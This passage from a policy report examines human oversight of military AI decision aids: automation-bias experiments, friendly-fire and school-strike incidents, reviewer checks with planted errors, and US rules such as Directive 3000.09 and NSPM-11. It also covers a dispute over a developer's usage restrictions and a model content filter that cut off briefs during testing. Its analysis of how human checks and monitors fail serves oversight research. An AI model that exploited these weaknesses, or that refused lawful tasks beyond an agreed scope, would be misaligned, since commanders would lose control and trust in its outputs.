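Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, overreliance among people who know a little, and a better balance among those who know the most. Overreliance in the middle group is plausible, but the other two labels are doubtful, because the most knowledgeable people changed their answers even less often than the supposedly averse novices. A switching rate alone can't show whether someone rejected the right advice. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. When AI advice led them to switch, their accuracy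 rose with their AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Few people were at the top of the scale, though, and only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as AI background and practice scores.

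The cadets therefore seem to have been better than the public at resisting bad advice, but it is less clear why. Nobody assigned cadets to different kinds of training, and they may have differed from the public in motivation or ability before they arrived. They were also better at the task itself, getting 77% correct during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public had a lot of exposure to AI in that time.

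Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates the problem. The number of trials they analysed is almost exactly what the design would produce if they included every easy round with AI advice, even when the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate among participants whose first answer was wrong could be higher or lower than 45%.

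Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. It was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in this experiment, so relying on it did not help. In the field, relying on such a description would help only if it was true and the tests covered the conditions at hand.

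### Random advice about whether to kill

People gave in to the machine more often in a study with a harder task. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes showing participants eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile.

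| | First experiment (135 people, in a laboratory) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the second experiment, people would have done better after a disagreement by tossing a coin. The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed their decisions 65% of the time with a version that displayed its answer in a text box, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid, so removing human-like features from military software would probably not solve this problem.

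Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust AI. That fairly describes the outcome, but participants had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. They never learned which answers were right, and they were only about 55% confident in their own. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, it would have disagreed with them in about 4 of the 12 trials in the first experiment instead of 6, a difference few people would notice. Participants did retain some judgement, since they were less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one.

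The participants were students and members of the public, and the researchers say the task did not resemble real military target identification. But officers who learn late or never whether a strike hit the right people also lack feedback, which was the participants' main difficulty.

People may not recognise how much they rely on a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no one who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. These statements are useful evidence of attitudes, but people whom the robot had swayed might well describe the final decision as their own.

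### Evidence from recent operations

In the best-documented recent case, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024, having mistaken them for anti-ship missiles. One crew ejected before a missile destroyed their jet, and a second missile passed within about two plane lengths of the other. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation.

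The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it was down that night. The data link that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable. The crew either did not hear or ignored calls to cease fire. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group and had not taken part in planning that day's mission. Investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and found that the team had failed to help the captain understand the situation again.

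Twenty-one years after the Patriot shootdowns, a crew again relied on an identification system without knowing that it had failed. This time there was more information to contradict the mistake, but the captain did not receive that information in a usable form. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives.

Much less is certain about AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. EconoTimes reported in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) that a United Nations mission had reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.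 David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said AI helped with the targeting but he believes a human made the final decision.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays more of Bloomberg's report. Officials involved in the inquiry reportedly named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, so the headline overstates the case against AI. If the account is right, a human's approval would have been a weak safeguard whatever the software did, because someone who checked the recommendation against the same old images would have found that it matched.

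The evidence from Somalia and Gaza is also unsettled. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced harm. This is a good reason to doubt claims that AI made those strikes safer, but it is weaker evidence that AI made them more dangerous, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time as the software.

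In Gaza, Israel has used a system called Lavender to help identify suspected fighters. Early reports alleged that people had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, a more careful reviewer might have approved many of the same strikes, because the reviewer's job was to apply the commanders' threshold.

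### When a human check does harm

Reviewers can also block good recommendations. In the earlier example with three reviewers, 342 of the 360 recommendations each hour are correct. If the reviewers wrongly reject 5% of those, they block 17 good recommendations to catch 14 bad ones. This trade-off gets worse as the software improves, as the team-accuracy formula implies.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a refusal. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a strike on a building, the commander can usually look again the next day, but people may die within minutes if a Patriot crew wrongly refuses to engage a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success, with no damage or deaths from the nine missiles it engaged. It also noted that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic operation that was poorly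 suited to the 2003 campaign. Requiring longer checks in every situation could have saved three aircrew in 2003 but led to many more deaths in a different war.

Removing the machine would not make decisions safe either. With clear images and no time limit, the young adults in Kahn and colleagues' public sample classified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The *Vincennes* crew was far better trained and still misread a climbing airliner. A fair test of a human veto would therefore compare people alone, the software alone, and both together under the same pressure.

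### Training, planted errors and second checks

Hawley quotes a recommendation from the Defense Science Board that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". This makes sense, because a crew that has only trained with correct alarms has practised responding quickly but not refusing. The cadets' results are encouraging, but the study did not test this kind of training. A direct test would give some crews drills with false alarms and others the same number of ordinary drills, then compare how often each group rejected wrong and correct advice.

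Exposure to failures also matters after training ends. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people overrelied more often on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. A staff could insert known errors into the review queue and remove them before anyone acted on them. If the software is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who checks 144 recommendations an hour will see only one or two real errors in that time. Checking six planted errors as well would take another two and a half minutes and would show whether the reviewer was still catching mistakes. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the fakes.

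Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only on request. Evidence from civilian tasks favours deliberating first, although this takes time that a missile crew may not have.

A second check can be very effective if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4%. But if the second reviewer sees the same screen and knows that a colleague has approved, the pair might miss nearly 20%. The second Patriot battery in the F/A-18 case seems to have been worse than no second check, because it added confidence but little information. Full second checks would also halve the number of recommendations a given staff could review, so they are best kept for irreversible actions.

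US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI second reviewer could help a great deal if it compares a target file with newer images or public maps and notices that a building has become a school, but it would help very little if it only confirmed that the file agreed with the database it came from.

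Some of the best checks take place before anyone is under time pressure. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that all aircrews test their IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that cockpit warnings cover every type of IFF failure. Either measure could have revealed the fault while the Tornado was still far from the Patriot battery and the crew had time to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

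## US rules on human judgement and responsible military AI

False-alarm drills, planted errors and second checks take time and staff, so a program on a tight schedule may skip them unless a rule requires them. The most detailed US rules on human judgement apply to autonomous weapons. Software that advises commanders, triages casualties or defends networks mostly comes under broader principles, which the Pentagon has not finished turning into testable requirements.

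### What binds a program

Statutes and the law of war bind a military AI program regardless of Pentagon policy. Presidential orders rank next in authority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, binds the agencies it addresses but gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, binds everyone in the department, although the department can revise it and waive some of its requirements. Strategies contain both orders to named officials and general aims.

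Which rules are binding can also change quickly. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which is to meet monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Read literally, that power would cover most of the department's own testing rules, but not safeguards that Congress had put into statute.

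### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

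This wording does not require a person to approve every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 because the right level depends on the situation. Their defence is reasonable, since a Patriot crew has far less time to decide than a commander planning a strike. But testers can't check whether a weapon allows appropriate judgement until someone specifies what that means for that weapon.

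Other parts of the directive are easier to check. The display must make clear to trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do. It must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request operator input. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.

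Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. If developers later change the algorithms, targets, missions or intended environment so much that the weapon no longer fits its approval, it needs both approvals again. It is unclear how many times a learned model could be retrained before the accumulated changes required new approval.

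Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the intended targets are objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exemption. These defensive weapons are more likely exempt because armed forces have used them for decades than because warning times are short. Short warning times explain why they fire automatically, but the review would take place years before any attack. The weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on testing and displays, but the risk of mistaking a crewed Tornado for a missile would not by itself trigger a senior review.

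Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. Legislative text catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory partly addresses these concerns by requiring the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. Congress could then object, but only after the waiver had taken effect.

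### Why most decision aids fall outside it

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. These exclusions probably cover most of the AI partners that DARPA has funded. Triage software from the In the Moment program (ITM) is not a weapon, and the program's cyber-defence agents fall under the cyberspace exclusion, even though ITM aims to delegate decisions without review of each one. The directive would also not cover the Army's Project Griffin agents, for the same reason, or the rescue desk's unarmed drones.

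Targeting software is harder to classify. Suppose Maven recommends a building and a pilot attacks it with a guided bomb. The directive covers the bomb, so the people who authorise its use must act with appropriate care and within the law of war. But the software that recommended the building may not count as part of a weapon. If it doesn't, the directive's display rules would apply to the bomb's controls but not to the screen where an officer would have to catch any mistake before approving the target. Just Security adds that nobody can say with confidence how the definitions classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

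A revision of the directive could settle this. NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September 2026, to update it, and ordered a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument this started in Washington over whether the existing safeguards are adequate. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Congress is working on its own rules, and a Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval does not make them law.

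### The five principles at the rescue desk

Decision aids do come under the AI Ethical Principles, which the defence secretary adopted in February 2020 for all of the department's AI. There are five:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
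- *Traceable*: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

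Under the traceability principle, the rescue software, which is weak in fog, would need records showing that its developers trained it mostly on clear-weather flights. It would not have to explain each recommendation, and the "relevant personnel" might be engineers who never meet the officer at the desk. The principle therefore makes a good audit possible but may not help anyone in the 20 seconds before Drone 2 can no longer turn back.

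Reliability depends on how the developers define the software's use. If they define it as searching in clear weather, an officer who uses it in fog is outside the tested use, and the display ought to make that obvious. If they define it as searching in any weather, they have to test it in fog and will discover the problem. But the principle sets no minimum score, so a squadron could test the software, record that it is right half the time in fog, and field it anyway. Testing throughout the software's life is more demanding because it implies new tests after each significant update or after engineers compress the model to fit a vehicle's computer.

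A governable system needs an off switch and someone watching its results to know when to use it. In fog, the software keeps making confident recommendations without crashing or behaving strangely, but the recommendations are worse. If the software has been assigning drones all night, the squadron also needs a plan for the ones already in the air when it is switched off.

The equitable principle covers only unintended bias, so its wording would not forbid a commander from deliberately setting ITM's affiliation focus to 0.9 so that the software favoured patients from the commander's own unit. The law of war might forbid it.

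### A strategy built on speed

In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which aims for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. Officials are to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates" (quoted in GovCIO Media), and a platform called GenAI.mil is to give three million personnel access to leading generative models.

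Speed has military value, since a good tool helps nobody while it is delayed. But adoption rates are a poor guide to whether a tool is good. They measure reliance, which improves decisions only when the advice is right. A staff that accepted every recommendation within two seconds, including the wrong ones, would score very well on both cycle time and adoption. The strategy also calls for metrics of how new AI affects the mission, which are harder to collect but much more informative.

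The strategy changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI", the department's name for putting the five principles into practice. Defense One (2026) quotes a section against models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and an order to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The department must also use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. These changes do not repeal the five principles, but officials are now likely to ask what a model's supplier might forbid before they ask how the model might fail.

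### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the department puts Responsible AI into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, cites 378 AI uses reported as of February. The true number is probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

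The department's working council for resolving Responsible AI problems, set up in 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that the council "is at risk of lapsing again" because it has no charter setting out members' roles or how often they meet. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during that time without meetings that collaboration would have helped with.

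*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 reported AI uses. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortage, since the military services do most of the implementation. But officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the current reorganisation. In April, the department's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 implementation plan as unfinished.

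GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, the broad aims behind the department's 64 tasks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified operational risks. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics, which makes the traceable principle hard to satisfy even for a willing buyer. These cases show that a system can get fairly far without a written definition of what "responsible" means for it. But GAO hand-picked the ten, so they can't show how common these gaps are among 378 or more cases, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025.

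GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations, but they were still open in late October.

### Delegated decisions and who answers for them

*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) says that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort differs from calibrated trust, but these measures could also help calibrate trust if the Air Force designs them to.

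At the rescue desk, doctrine would determine which decisions a squadron may delegate, and training would have to cover this software's weaknesses. The Air Force plans to bring every airman to a baseline of AI literacy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*, but as of May 2026 it had not announced a start date. A general course also would not teach the officer that this program chooses badly in fog.

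Permissions are the most concrete of the three, because ordinary software can enforce them. For example, an agent might be allowed to send any drone with more than enough fuel to return, except the last one available, and none when visibility is below a kilometre. Testers could run 10,000 simulated nights and count how often the agent broke a limit, without understanding how it chooses between drones.

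Written limits like these also make responsibility easier to assign. Without them, everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else. If the agent sends a drone into fog because a commander set the visibility limit too low, the commander is responsible. If the agent violates the limit, the people who built or tested it are at fault.

US policy states in general terms that people remain responsible for military decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes Pentagon strategies that leave this responsibility with military leaders and authorised personnel. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 also makes commanders accountable, but its accountability clause mainly covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and says little about mistaken strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets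 Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this accountability runs through the chain of command, not outside regulators. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's commitments on rights as "lip service".

Just Security describes a case that the general rule doesn't settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones search the area for individual tanks. If the drones then attack something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation is responsible. A time limit on the approval would help. If the limit were 15 minutes, for example, the swarm would then need new approval, and whoever gave it would be responsible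 for attacks in the new situation.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the test case for "any lawful use". Early in 2026 it refused to remove its restrictions on military use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare and for surveillance of US citizens, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which led to a ban on government use of its technology.

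The disagreement is over who may add limits beyond those in the law. The government holds that this authority belongs to the constitutional chain of command. NSPM-11 therefore orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. There is also a practical concern, since a staff would not want to discover in the middle of an operation that its AI has a content filter like the one that cut short some of Claude's briefs in the *MA-Bench* tests.

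The case for Anthropic's position is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea for a particular model. Aircraft manufacturers set maximum speeds, and nobody regards this as interfering with command. A developer that knows its model is unreliable at choosing targets has a similar reason to exclude autonomous weapons. This argument is weaker for the surveillance restriction, which is more about what a government should be allowed to do than what the model can do reliably. Supporters of that restriction have to argue that the law does not yet adequately address AI, and that a supplier may decline to help until it does.

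The form of a limit also matters. A contract clause doesn't change what the officer sees on screen, so an army could reasonably accept it. A refusal trained into the model might appear on that screen with 12 seconds left, so the army would at least need a list of what the model refuses, tested before the mission. A company-controlled switch could remove the whole system, so an army could reasonably reject it.

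The courts have been deciding narrower questions. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that Hegseth made two designations under different statutes. A federal court in California blocked one in March, and in August found it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The other went to the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess the defence secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law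 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

### No firmer standard abroad

International talks have not produced a clearer rule. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2013, and in 2016 they agreed to set up a group of government experts. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. According to Just Security, the talks have fallen short partly because countries disagree about how to define such a weapon.

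Many participants in talks on an autonomous weapons treaty prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Control suggests that a person can still intervene after launch, whereas a commander can exercise judgement before launch and not intervene afterwards. In practice, "meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate". A treaty on autonomous weapons would also share the directive's main gap, because it would not by itself cover software that recommends a target to a person.

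### Duties that a system can fail

The directive orders officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethical principles into practice. Some of the duties would be fairly easy to test:

| Duty | A test that a system could fail | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Work as expected in realistic conditions | Trials in each intended condition, against opponents who adapt | The minimum acceptable score |
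| Be readily understandable to trained operators | Operators say what the system will do next, under a real deadline | How many must get it right |
| Traceable | An auditor reconstructs a past recommendation from the records | Access to suppliers' data and methods |
| Governable | Testers plant a fault and time how long people take to notice it and stop the system | Who watches when nobody reviews each decision |
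| Appropriate human judgement | None agreed | What "appropriate" means for each system |
| Personnel remain responsible | None in advance; an inquiry may show it afterwards | Which person answers for which limit |

NSPM-11 ordered officials to submit standard AI testing methods within 120 days, which could help with the first four. The last two are still mostly declarations. For responsibility, a program could at least keep a signed record of who set each limit and who approved each version of the software.

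A program could test human judgement by measuring the share of wrong advice that operators reject. The team-accuracy formula gives the share they have to reject before their veto improves on the software alone, and the program could make that the minimum. It could test operators with planted errors at the speed and workload of real operations. Operators who fell short would need a better display, more time or different training before anyone could count their approval as a safeguard.
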